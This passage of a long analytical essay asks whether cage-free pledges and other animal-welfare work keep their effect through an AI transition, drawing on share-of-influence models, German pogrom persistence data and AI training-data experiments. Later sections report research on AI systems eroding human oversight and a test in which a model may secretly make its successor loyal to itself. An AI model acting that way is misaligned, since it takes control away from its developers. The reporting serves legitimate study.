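Prices explain little about which companies fell into which group. Some broke their promises well before the bird flu outbreak. Open Philanthropy noted in 2019 that Marriott and Burger King had postponed pledges due in 2015 and 2017. The retreat also continued after eggs had become cheap again. Chick-fil-A was already blaming bird flu in mid-2025, as Bollard and Buckland noted, and in spring 2026 it still cited bird flu as the reason it might miss its year-end deadline, according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain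 Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*. In September 2026 Kraft Heinz issued a policy that commits it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, according to LiveNews.co.nz.

Companies in the same line of business also behaved differently under the same prices. The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) reported that Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey had reached 100 percent cage-free, while Sustainable Food Business' *US food manufacturers abandoning cage-free commitments* reported that others, including Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, had quietly given up. Bird flu was a weak reason to stay with cages, because by mid-2025 it had reduced the supply of caged eggs more than the supply of cage-free eggs.

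West was therefore right that high prices give companies an excuse. But every company that buys eggs in America had that excuse, and most of those with deadlines up to 2024 did not use it. A better excuse would presumably tempt more of them, but that doesn't mean nearly all would use it.

Pressure from campaigners seems to matter more. Animal groups campaigned against Ahold Delhaize for a year, with protests at its headquarters near Amsterdam and advertisements during the Super Bowl. In March 2026 the company kept its later deadline but set targets for every two years and agreed to report its progress annually. A pledge lasts partly because someone is ready to put pressure on the company if it breaks its promise. An estimate of q for an egg pledge should therefore allow for the chance that the campaign groups disappear, or lose their influence on the public, while the company survives.

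Cage-free eggs also did not fall to zero at companies that broke their pledges. They made up about 70 percent of Target's egg sales in 2023, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. Bollard and Buckland estimated that seven of the laggards, including Walmart and Kroger, were each at least a quarter cage-free, which kept more than 30 million hens out of cages. They added that state laws may be the main cause, in which case the pledges deserve little credit. Whatever the cause, companies that abandoned their pledges usually kept part of the change, so it looks reduced rather than erased.

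We can't determine q from any of this, because an AI transition could bring much heavier pressure than bird flu did, or make eggs so cheap to produce that the usual excuses are no longer convincing.

### Vanished, unknown or harmful

Someone might count effects after the transition as zero because they believe that the effects will probably be gone, that nobody knows how large they will be, or that nobody knows whether they will be good or bad. Vaintrob and West hold versions of all three beliefs. Only the first belief supports a reset model with a low q. The points about McDonald's, eggs and cages are evidence for the first belief, and they are fairly persuasive for company pledges.

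Not knowing how large an effect will be doesn't justify counting it as zero. Suppose a company survives the transition and keeps its promise, but nobody can predict how many eggs it will buy. If every amount between none and today's level is equally likely, the expected fraction kept, k, is one half. Zero is the lowest value in that range, so choosing it is a confident and pessimistic forecast. The pledge in the earlier example had 29 million hen-years at stake after a transition in 2028, so using zero instead of one half would lower the estimate by 14.5 million hen-years.

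Not knowing whether a project's later effects will be good or bad can justify counting them as zero, but for a different reason. Suppose a project will later do either an amount of good equal to B or the same amount of harm, with even odds. Its expected later value is zero, as it would be if the transition had erased everything, but its effect persists at full strength. If further research moved the odds to 55 to 45 in favor of good, the expected value would rise to a tenth of B. Under a reset with q at zero, research about direction could not change the expected value, because no effect would remain.

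West gave an example of a well-intended measure that might cause harm if it lasted. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth includes a right of all beings not to have their genetic structure modified in ways that threaten their integrity or healthy functioning. Many advocates might welcome this right, but West thinks it would be bad to lock it in, because it could stop people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain.

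Vaintrob and West have a similar worry about efforts to give AI systems a concern for farmed animals. If farming were about to die out for economic reasons, a system with a clumsy version of that concern might keep it going. A commenter, Alistair Stewart, imagined a system that aims to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and opposes abolishing farming because it could not pursue that aim without farms. Dickens replied that a superintelligent system that could misread its purpose so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway.

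Harm is much less of a worry with an egg pledge. A promise not to buy eggs from caged hens could conceivably backfire, perhaps by making customers more comfortable eating eggs, but it is far more likely to stop having any effect. A low q is a reasonable guess for the pledge, whereas the main doubt about a lasting declaration of rights is whether its effects will be good.

Whether to count effects after the transition as zero by default should depend on the kind of effect. Any charity can invent a story in which its work lasts for centuries, so it makes sense to require a specific reason before counting such effects. A company's promise about eggs lasts only if the company, its managers' goodwill and a market for eggs last, so it is fair to ask for evidence that they will. But a child saved by a malaria charity needs only to go on living, and most people who expect humanity to survive the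 transition already expect that.

The reason for counting later effects as zero also affects which projects a donor should prefer. If a project's effects will vanish, the donor should prefer projects that bring benefits sooner. If the effects will last but might turn out to be harmful, earlier benefits don't protect against that harm, and the donor should prefer projects that could be reversed later.

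## How does an effect shrink when its author's share of influence falls?

Oscar D, a commenter on the review by Vaintrob and West, suggested a starting point other than zero. As a very rough approximation, Oscar D expects that the richer and more powerful people are today, the more their values will count in the future. Oscar D therefore thinks the future will probably treat animals better if more people care about animals when the transition comes, or if those who do are richer and more powerful. A campaign could then keep some of its effect even after every company and law it dealt with had gone, because the people it persuaded would still have some influence. How much it keeps depends on how their share of influence changes.

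### The share formula

Let x be the influence that a group has over some outcome, and R the influence that everyone else has over it. The group's share is

x/(x + R)

Influence may come from money, votes, legal authority or anything else that affects the outcome, as long as it can all be measured in the same unit. Suppose for now that a group with 1 percent of the influence gets 1 percent of what it wants, although many real decisions don't work like that.

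Suppose a group of animal advocates has 1 unit of influence over how the world treats animals, and everyone else has 99. The transition then adds 900 units, which might belong to new companies, newly rich investors or the AI systems themselves.

| What the transition does | Advocates' units | Total units | Advocates' share | Fraction kept, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the new influence goes to unrelated newcomers | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
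| All the new influence follows existing shares | 10 on average | 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Half goes to newcomers, half follows the original shares | 5.5 on average | 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.55 |
| All of it goes to newcomers, and the old influence becomes worthless | 0 | 900 | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, the advocates keep the same money and supporters, but everyone else's influence grows tenfold. The advocates' share of influence falls to about a tenth of what it was, and the effects of their earlier campaigns shrink by about the same proportion. For example, a campaign that raised their influence from 1 unit to 2 would add 0.98 percentage points to their share before the transition and 0.10 after it.

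The last row shows a reset. Influence becomes worthless when the institution it works through disappears. Friendly contacts in a farm ministry, for example, would become worthless if AI systems took over the ministry's work. The reset model is therefore an extreme case of the share model, and it requires both that the old influence lose all its worth and that none of the new influence come from it. If the new influence is distributed according to existing shares before the old influence becomes worthless, the advocates end up with about 9 of the 900 remaining units, still 1 percent. A foundation could lose every contact it had and still keep its share if its investments had grown enough to pay for new ones.

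Very strong dilution is also hard to tell from a reset. If the newcomers bring 99,900 units instead of 900, the advocates' share falls to 0.001 percent even though none of their influence becomes worthless.

The result in the third row depends on the order of events. The 0.55 percent assumes that half of the new influence is divided according to the shares people had before any newcomers arrived. If the newcomers come first and the other 450 units are then divided according to the shares at that point, most of those units go to the newcomers and the advocates end up with 0.18 percent. If both kinds of influence arrive evenly mixed, the advocates end up with about 0.32 percent.

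### New influence that copies the old

The 1 percent in the second row is an average over very different results. The standard model for this kind of growth is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with 1 red ball and 99 white ones. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this 900 times. If the red balls represent the advocates' influence, each new unit is more likely to go to those who already have a lot, much as wealth earns returns and popular causes attract recruits.

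On average, the red share does not change. If x of the T balls are red, the chance of drawing red is x/T, so the expected number of red balls after the draw is x + x/T. Dividing that by the new total, T + 1, gives x/T again.

Individual results vary widely. The chance that the advocates gain nothing in all 900 draws is 99/100 × 100/101 × ... × 998/999, which simplifies to 99/999, or about 10 percent. In that case their share falls to 0.1 percent, the same share they would have if the newcomers were unrelated to them. The median result is 0.7 percent. About one time in twenty the advocates end up with 3 percent or more, and runs like these raise the average to 1 percent.

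The range is narrower if the advocates' influence comes in smaller pieces. With 10 red balls and 990 white ones, and 9,000 draws, the average share of red balls is still 1 percent, but the standard deviation falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.3. A movement with many small donors should therefore have a more predictable future than one with a single patron and the same budget.

When new influence copies existing influence, influence gained early also has a larger effect. One extra unit before the transition raises the advocates' average final share from 1 percent to 1.98 percent, while one extra unit afterwards raises it only to 1.10 percent. If all the new influence goes to newcomers, an extra unit adds about 0.10 percentage points whether the advocates gain it before or after the transition.

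Oscar D thought that somebody who cares mainly about animals, and whose median forecast for transformative AI is less than ten years away, should probably invest money now and give it away later, because donors will know better what to fund once they have seen how things turn out. Under the share model, the choice also depends on how money and public sympathy for animals fare during the transition. Money in a broad stock fund may grow with the economy, which is close to copying. Public sympathy for hens might spread in the same way, or it might stay where it is while others gain power. Investing first is better if money grows more reliably than sympathy spreads, but worse if the transition makes money less useful for changing how people treat animals.

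### When the biggest grow fastest

If everyone's wealth grows at the same exponential rate, shares of wealth don't change. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that countries have lately doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both keep growing at that rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

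Davidson thinks advanced AI could make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising. People could spend output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to pay for still more of them. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. In his illustrative equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies this equation to two countries that start with 60 and 40 units of output and do not trade. The larger one grows by 1 percent a year at first.

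| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller country's output nearly triples, but its share of the total falls from 40 percent to 2 percent. Under the equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite in year 100, which physical limits would prevent.

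Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away. He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

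He is most troubled by the objection that countries behind the leader can copy its technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. Whether the lead would last therefore depends partly on how soon AI systems took over the research.

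A company's share could rise even faster. Davidson imagines a company that monopolises the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while everyone else together has about $400 trillion. If its capital could build copies of itself and double every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, and its share would have risen from 0.25 percent to 56 percent. He thought this unlikely right after the arrival of human-level AI, when he expects such capital to double about once a year. He later added that a burst of progress in AI software could make it more plausible.

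Belonging to the winning bloc may not protect anyone for long. If 51 of 100 equal people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a government with power over all 51, could stop this.

The worst case for the advocates is to have all their influence in a place that falls behind. If Poland's share of the world economy collapsed, a Polish charity might keep its full say over Polish hens, and its work for them would keep its effect, but any influence it hoped to have on the world's farming rules would shrink. Expansion into space could make that loss permanent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, and Davidson suggests that countries might claim the rest in proportion to their output when the technology to capture it becomes available. A country that had fallen behind only temporarily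 would then keep its small share for good.

### When the human share falls

The newcomers in the share model can also be AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose most of its influence to AI systems without any of them seizing power.

In their account, people keep economies and governments roughly in line with human interests in two ways. They do so deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Companies also depend on people as workers and customers, and governments depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can neglect people for long. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human control will lose to those that don't, and this dependence will fade. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want. Companies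 could also spend their growing profits on persuading the state and the public to allow more automation, which would make the process harder to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Since that share lasted through electricity, cars and computers, it could equally suggest that workers will keep it through AI. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. Their argument therefore depends on how far automation goes, because people who keep an important part of the work also keep some of the protection that comes from being needed.

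How much influence a movement loses would depend on where its members' income comes from. Suppose that economic influence is proportional to income, that wages make up 60 percent of income and returns on capital 40 percent, and that the transition reduces wages to nothing while governments redistribute nothing. A movement whose members earn 1 percent of all wages and own no capital would lose all its economic influence, because its share of total income would fall from 0.6 percent to zero. If its members instead owned 1 percent of all capital and earned no wages, its share would rise from 0.4 percent to 1 percent, multiplying its economic influence by 2.5.

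People could lose influence while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their peoples have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

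If advocates have 1 percent of all human influence, and the human share of total influence falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, the advocates' share of the total falls to 0.1 percent, as in the first row of the table of four cases. They would keep 1 percent if the AI systems acted for people in proportion to the influence those people already had. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human oversight could ensure this, because the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to check. If so, much depends on the systems' values, which come partly from their training text.

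A smaller share of the economy doesn't always mean a smaller share of influence over a particular outcome. AI systems don't eat eggs, so even if they did 90 percent of the world's buying, human shoppers might still account for nearly all the demand for eggs, and a campaign that had changed those shoppers' minds could keep most of its effect on hens. The campaign would lose more of its effect on decisions in which AI systems had a stake, such as how much land to leave for farms.

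### A threshold below which shares stop counting

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking decisive coalitions rather than shares of influence in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many members of the minimal ones are human.

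They describe three ways people could lose power. Institutions could automate people out of decisions, AI systems could gain a say of their own, or AI systems could choose which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls the last the most subtle, because people would not know about the options a system had left out. This third way is also the hardest for the share formula to capture, since people could keep every vote while their votes mattered less and less.

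In the formal model's end point, which Moon and Boudreaux call a terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Everyone outside that coalition has no influence, whereas the formula x/(x + R) stays above zero as long as x does.

A smooth decline in influence can end in a sudden loss. Suppose AI systems replace the human members of a five-person committee one at a time, and the committee decides by majority. Any three members who agree can settle a vote, so the remaining humans can still do so together after two replacements, but not after the third.

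| Human members | Human share of votes | Groups of three humans that can settle a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 |

The human share of votes falls in equal steps, but the humans can no longer decide a vote by themselves once the third AI system joins. The two remaining humans can still affect results if the AI systems sometimes disagree. If the three systems always vote alike, the humans have 40 percent of the votes but no effect on any result. Using the share of votes to estimate k would then give 0.4 when the true value is zero.

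A terminal state would probably last. Boudreaux explains in RAND's interview that the AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Gafni (2025), which studies groups that vote on their own voting rules, also suggests that such a state would last. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no other rule can replace it in such a vote. In one version of the problem, where voters treat one another's future opinions as independent and unbiased, he proved that only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. Shares of influence can recover while a group can still vote to divide power differently, but a dictator can refuse any change.

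The share model therefore describes the decline until some threshold, and the reset model describes what happens to outsiders beyond it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two in its notation, using one number between 0 and 1 for how much influence people have at a given time and another for the probability of avoiding its permanent loss. It warns that a low value of one does not mean the same as a low value of the other. If people have an 80 percent chance of avoiding permanent loss, and would keep half their influence in that case, the expected fraction kept is 0.4. A certain fall to 0.4 has the same expected value, but in the first case there is a one in five chance that people keep nothing.

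What people achieved before the threshold can survive even if they lose all influence after it. If advocates had persuaded the eventual members of the ruling coalition to care about animals, that concern might last as long as the coalition did. If they had persuaded only people outside the coalition, the same loss of influence would erase their effect.

### Six centuries in German towns

Nobody has observed an AI transition, but economists have measured how long local attitudes last and what weakens them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) provides one of the longest records. When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. In some German towns, but not all, residents murdered their Jewish neighbors. The paper compares 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the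 world wars. Of these towns, 72 percent had a pogrom during the plague.

German towns with a medieval pogrom were six times as likely as other towns to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and the Nazi Party's vote share there in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. An index of six signs of modern hostility, including deportations, attacks on synagogues and letters to an antisemitic newspaper, was about 0.3 standard deviations higher in these towns. These differences appeared even though Germany had had almost no Jews for centuries after 1550. Still, the correlation between medieval pogroms and attacks in the 1920s was only 0.17, so a town's medieval record was a poor predictor of later attacks.

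Voigtländer and Voth's account of migration amounts to a share model. About 2 percent of a typical town's people were newcomers in each generation before 1820, and they assumed 10 percent after that. At those rates, more than half of the inhabitants in 1920, 19 generations after 1350, would have had direct ancestors who lived in the same town in 1350. If only parents passed on the hostility, k would be a little over 0.5 in 1920. A city that grew tenfold through immigration alone would have a k of 0.1.

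The results for different kinds of town fit this pattern. In the 36 towns of the Hanseatic League, a northern German trading association, the link between medieval and modern hostility was essentially zero. In southern Germany, a medieval pogrom was associated with a modern index 0.38 standard deviations higher in a town of average openness to trade, but only 0.08 higher in a town one standard deviation more open. In cities that had grown unusually fast since 1750, mostly through immigration, the medieval record did not predict modern hostility.

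Another explanation Voigtländer and Voth offer for the trading towns is that hostility to outsiders cost them more. If so, the attitude weakened because it was expensive, and the share of newcomers mattered less. For fast-growing cities, they could test one rival explanation, industrialisation, which no longer had a significant effect once they allowed for population growth.

The Nazi vote shows dilution over a much shorter time. In 1930 the party won about five times as many votes as in 1928, but its extra support in towns with medieval pogroms, about 1.4 percentage points, had not grown and was no longer statistically significant. By 1933 medieval pogroms no longer predicted where the party did well. Voigtländer and Voth infer that the number of Nazi voters with deep-rooted antisemitic motives stayed about the same while other voters joined them.

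### Traditions in unstable climates

An AI transition would also change the circumstances in which people use what earlier generations taught them. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) studies when people stop relying on tradition. In its model, people in each generation choose between two actions, and which is better depends on the environment. Traditionalists copy someone from the previous generation, while everyone else gives up some payoff to find out which action is better. In each generation, a shock sets the environment anew with probability d.

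If the right action adds 1 to the payoff, the wrong one subtracts 1, and learning subtracts 0.5, the share of traditionalists settles at (0.5 − d)/(0.5 × (1 − d)). This share shrinks smoothly as the world becomes less stable, from 89 percent when d is 0.1 to 67 percent when d is 0.25 and 33 percent when d is 0.4. It reaches zero when d is 0.5 and stays there for every higher value.

The model also covers a single shock that makes an old custom harmful. People who make the effort to learn drop the custom at once, while traditionalists go on copying their elders. If 67 percent of people are traditionalists and no further shock comes, about 67 percent still follow the custom in the first generation after the shock, 44 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. The custom declines much faster where tradition was already weak. If 33 percent are traditionalists, only 11 percent follow it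 in the second generation.

Each of these steps is a whole generation, and an AI transition might take less than one. That supports Michael St Jules's argument that people's tastes and values would mostly survive a transition if the people did. But the model leaves out the possibility that much of the next "generation" will consist of AI systems, which could learn with almost no effort and have little reason to copy anyone's customs.

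To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the average temperature where people's ancestors lived had varied between 70 successive generations, from AD 500 to 1900. Across 75 countries, those with more variable ancestral climates placed less importance on tradition in surveys. A one-standard-deviation increase in variability was associated with a score about 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Variability explained about 15 percent of the differences between countries. Giuliano and Nunn also found that the children of immigrants to the United States were less likely to marry within their ancestral group, or to speak its language at home, if their ancestors came from places with more variable climates. Indigenous groups in the United States and Canada whose ancestors had lived in such climates were less likely to still speak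 their own languages.

Some changes are too fast for any gradual model. Giuliano and Nunn mention the village of Peri, on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which both gave up their traditional practices for European ones within a generation. They also mention Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and abandoned their values for slavery and privateering. A reset better describes what happened to the specific customs these people dropped.

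### Doubts about the evidence

The economist Morgan Kelly objects that studies of this kind will find links that are not there if their statistical tests ignore the similarity of neighbouring places. Such places tend to share soil, religion, dialect and economic history, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variable in more than two dozen published studies with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In many cases the random numbers predicted the modern outcome at least as well as the real history had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

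The usual reply is that this problem is worst in comparisons of distant regions, and that careful studies compare neighbours or people who live in the same place. The German study is partly protected because areas with very high and very low Nazi votes in 1928 often lay side by side, which a broad regional trend would not produce. Giuliano and Nunn compared immigrants' children who lived in the same American city, so differences between cities cannot explain their results. But those families' ancestral homelands still formed regional clusters, so Kelly's objection applies to the homelands too.

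Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) replicated the climate study in a paper with the same title, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, and found several major inconsistencies between the article's descriptions of its individual-level analyses and its computer code. The journal published a correction, but Bertoli and colleagues report that several problems remain and affect a substantial part of the observations. When they made the code match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". Their criticism concerns the individual-level analyses, so it does not directly affect the comparison of 75 countries, but that comparison is the most exposed to Kelly's objection.

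The German results most relevant to dilution rest on fewer cases than the main finding. The result for trading cities depends on 36 Hanseatic towns, and the one for fast-growing cities on 110 places with early population figures. Both show the smaller effect we would expect when newcomers make up more of the population, so their direction is easier to believe than their size. Even the direction may not hold for AI, because most migrants to a German town came from nearby and could pick up local attitudes from their neighbours, whereas AI systems will acquire theirs in other ways.

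## Does a share of AI training data give a matching share of influence over AI systems?

If AI systems come to hold much of the world's influence, earlier work could still have an effect through the text those systems learn from. The simplest estimate is that a group's share of influence over a system equals its share of that text.

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token counts equally in the score that developers try to improve during pretraining, so a document of n tokens accounts for n/N of the score when the training text totals N tokens. If the training text doubles in length, that fraction halves. The simple hypothesis is that the document's influence on the finished model also falls in proportion to 1/N.

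If influence over a model is proportional to share of its training data, small groups have little hope of shaping large models. Suppose volunteers write 125 passages of 300 tokens each. Their 37,500 tokens would be one part in 400 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and that share would shrink each time developers added more text.

### 125 edits to Wikipedia

A group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians has made about that many additions to Wikipedia. Its volunteers add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They had made 125 edits to 115 pages when Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) looked for the edits' effect on language models in *Small edits, large models*. Gnauck belongs to the group. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which makes synthetic training text and which Harris called Compassion in Machine Learning.

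Brazilek and colleagues used three methods. One, TrackStar, compares how a model would adjust after training on a document with how it would adjust after training on a question. If the two adjustments point the same way, the document should help with the question. They paired each of 36 of the group's sections with another section of the same article, then ranked all 72 for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same organisations. On a Meta model with eight billion parameters (internal numbers), the animal welfare sections filled 68 percent of the top five places for the animal welfare questions, compared with 52 percent for the other questions, which is about what chance would give.

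The other two methods involved fine-tuning, or further training, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned it on 118 of the group's passages mixed with 118 random pieces of Wikipedia. They then used a method called MAGIC, which works backwards through the training steps, to estimate how much worse the model would have predicted the questions without each passage. They repeated this with the passages in five different orders. All ten of the most influential passages for the animal welfare questions came from the volunteers in every order, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions. Passages with dated, specific content, such as a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages, ranked high most often, unlike brief statements of a politician's position.

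Finally, they trained one copy of the small model only on the volunteers' passages and another only on the random ones. They compared the copies by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the animal welfare text, perplexity was 11.9 before this training, 8.4 for the copy trained on such text and 12.4 for the other copy.

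These results show that, as one would expect, a model trained on text about animal welfare gets better at predicting such text. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but according to the methods section each copy trained on one of the two sets of passages and then predicted both. Some of the gain may therefore come from memorizing the same sentences. Brazilek and colleagues measured only how well a model predicts text, and they acknowledge that they did not test what a chatbot says in conversation.

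### Is the dilution only two- to fivefold?

Brazilek and colleagues accept that a document's influence should fall roughly as 1/N, where N is the size of the training set, but argue that the largest models dilute the volunteers' edits only two to five times as much as their small model did. Developers give Wikipedia extra weight and may train on it several times. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, Brazilek and colleagues assume that Wikipedia gets three times the normal weight and that the model sees it three times. They also assume that their small model trained on one trillion tokens. The larger model's dilution is then 15/(3 × 3 × 1), or about 1.7, times the small model's.

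The figure of 15 trillion is right for at least one family of models, Meta's Llama 3. For most of the best-known systems, nobody outside the company can check it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* that many commercial developers do not even disclose the size of their training sets.

The figure of one trillion pretraining tokens for the small model is wrong. *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's own description of the model, gives a total of up to nine trillion. With nine in place of one, the formula gives 0.19, which would mean that the edits had about five times as much influence on the larger model as on the smaller. This odd result arises because the formula applies the extra weight for Wikipedia only to the large model. If the weight were the same for both models, it would cancel, and the ratio would be 15/9, or about 1.7 again. The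 formula may also count one thing twice, since repeating a text is a common way of giving it more weight. With a single factor of three and the original trillion tokens, the answer would be 5, the top of the range that Brazilek and colleagues give.

These corrections all matter less than the difference between the experiments and pretraining. MAGIC and the perplexity test measured the effect of the volunteers' passages when they make up half or all of a small batch of extra text, not when they are mixed into the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. If the passages are 300 tokens long and Wikipedia is counted nine times, their share of a 15-trillion-token corpus is about one part in 44 million, which is about 22 million times smaller than a half. Their influence need not fall by as much as their share, but experiments with such large shares give no information about the influence of such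 a small one.

Brazilek and colleagues also argue that other sources reinforce the edits. News reports, trade magazines and press releases describe the same broken pledges, so a large model learns the association from many documents. It probably does, but if the model would have learned about a supermarket's broken promise from the trade press anyway, the Wikipedia passage has little effect.

Their claim that larger models retain more from each document is stronger, because other experiments support it. They also claim that the edits have already shaped today's leading models, but that can be true only of edits that volunteers made before a model's developer stopped collecting text, which for the small Meta model was December 2023.

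An edit to Wikipedia can also affect a chatbot that looks up the page while answering, whatever the size of its training corpus. The effect lasts as long as the passage stays on the page and chatbots keep consulting it.

### Adding more text around the same documents

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran an experiment closer to the one needed to test the 1/N hypothesis. They pretrained models from scratch on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added the same passages to both corpora, some once and others up to 256 times, including extracts from books, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger.

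On nearly every test, the model trained on the larger corpus remembered a passage less well than the model trained on the smaller one, when both corpora contained the same number of copies. So dilution is real, at least for memory, and the hypothesis is right about the direction of the effect.

However, the amounts needed are very small. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion tokens, an eight-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail about the person almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography. If the biography is 100 tokens long, the 16 copies make up about one part in 60 million of the corpus. Wei and colleagues also found that the eight-billion-parameter model remembered more than a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same 500 billion tokens. Developers have tended to increase both model size and the amount of text, which have opposite effects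 on how much a model remembers about a given person.

Two documents with the same share of the corpus can also have very different effects depending on when they appear in training, which the fraction n/N leaves out. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model had not memorised them. The model memorised more when they inserted the same passages only in the last quarter than when they spread the copies throughout.

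A model may also remember a text without acting on it. Models that had memorised some of a test's questions mostly did no better on the others. On one test of common sense, they did worse on memorised questions put in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Similarly, a model might be able to recite a passage about the suffering of hens yet give no more weight to hens when somebody asks for advice on building a barn.

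An experiment from October 2025 found that a nearly constant number of documents, rather than a constant share of the corpus, can implant one narrow behaviour in models of very different sizes, which is direct evidence against the hypothesis. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites this experiment in support of its approach. A concern for animals may need far more documents, because it would have to affect answers to thousands of different questions, many of which other texts also address.

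### One percent of the text and 36 points

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly make AI systems behave badly. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents to one model's corpus, about 1 percent of the tokens, in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and does the right thing. Another model got the same amount of text in which the AI does the wrong thing. They also trained a model on a corpus with most of the text about AI removed.

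Tice and colleagues then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles. The researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

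| Training text | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

If influence matched share, 1 percent of the text could not have cut the rate of bad choices from 45 percent to 9 percent. If the model simply blended its sources, and the added documents always favoured the good action, the rate would have fallen only to about 44.6 percent. To reach 9 percent, those documents would have needed 80 percent of the weight.

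The documents about bad behaviour made up just as much of the corpus. By the same reasoning, a rise from 45 to 51 percent means they had 11 percent of the weight, and they had none on the textbook questions. No fixed ratio of text to influence fits both results.

One reason for the difference may be that a model choosing at random between two actions would make the bad choice half the time, and the model trained on ordinary web text already made it 45 percent of the time. The good documents gave the model a consistent habit, while the bad documents only moved it from nearly random choices to random ones.

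Most of the effect survived the later stages of training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25, leaving about 70 percent of it, because post-training improved the ordinary model and left the other unchanged. A cage-free pledge loses some of its effect in the same way when a law later requires other companies to go cage-free too.

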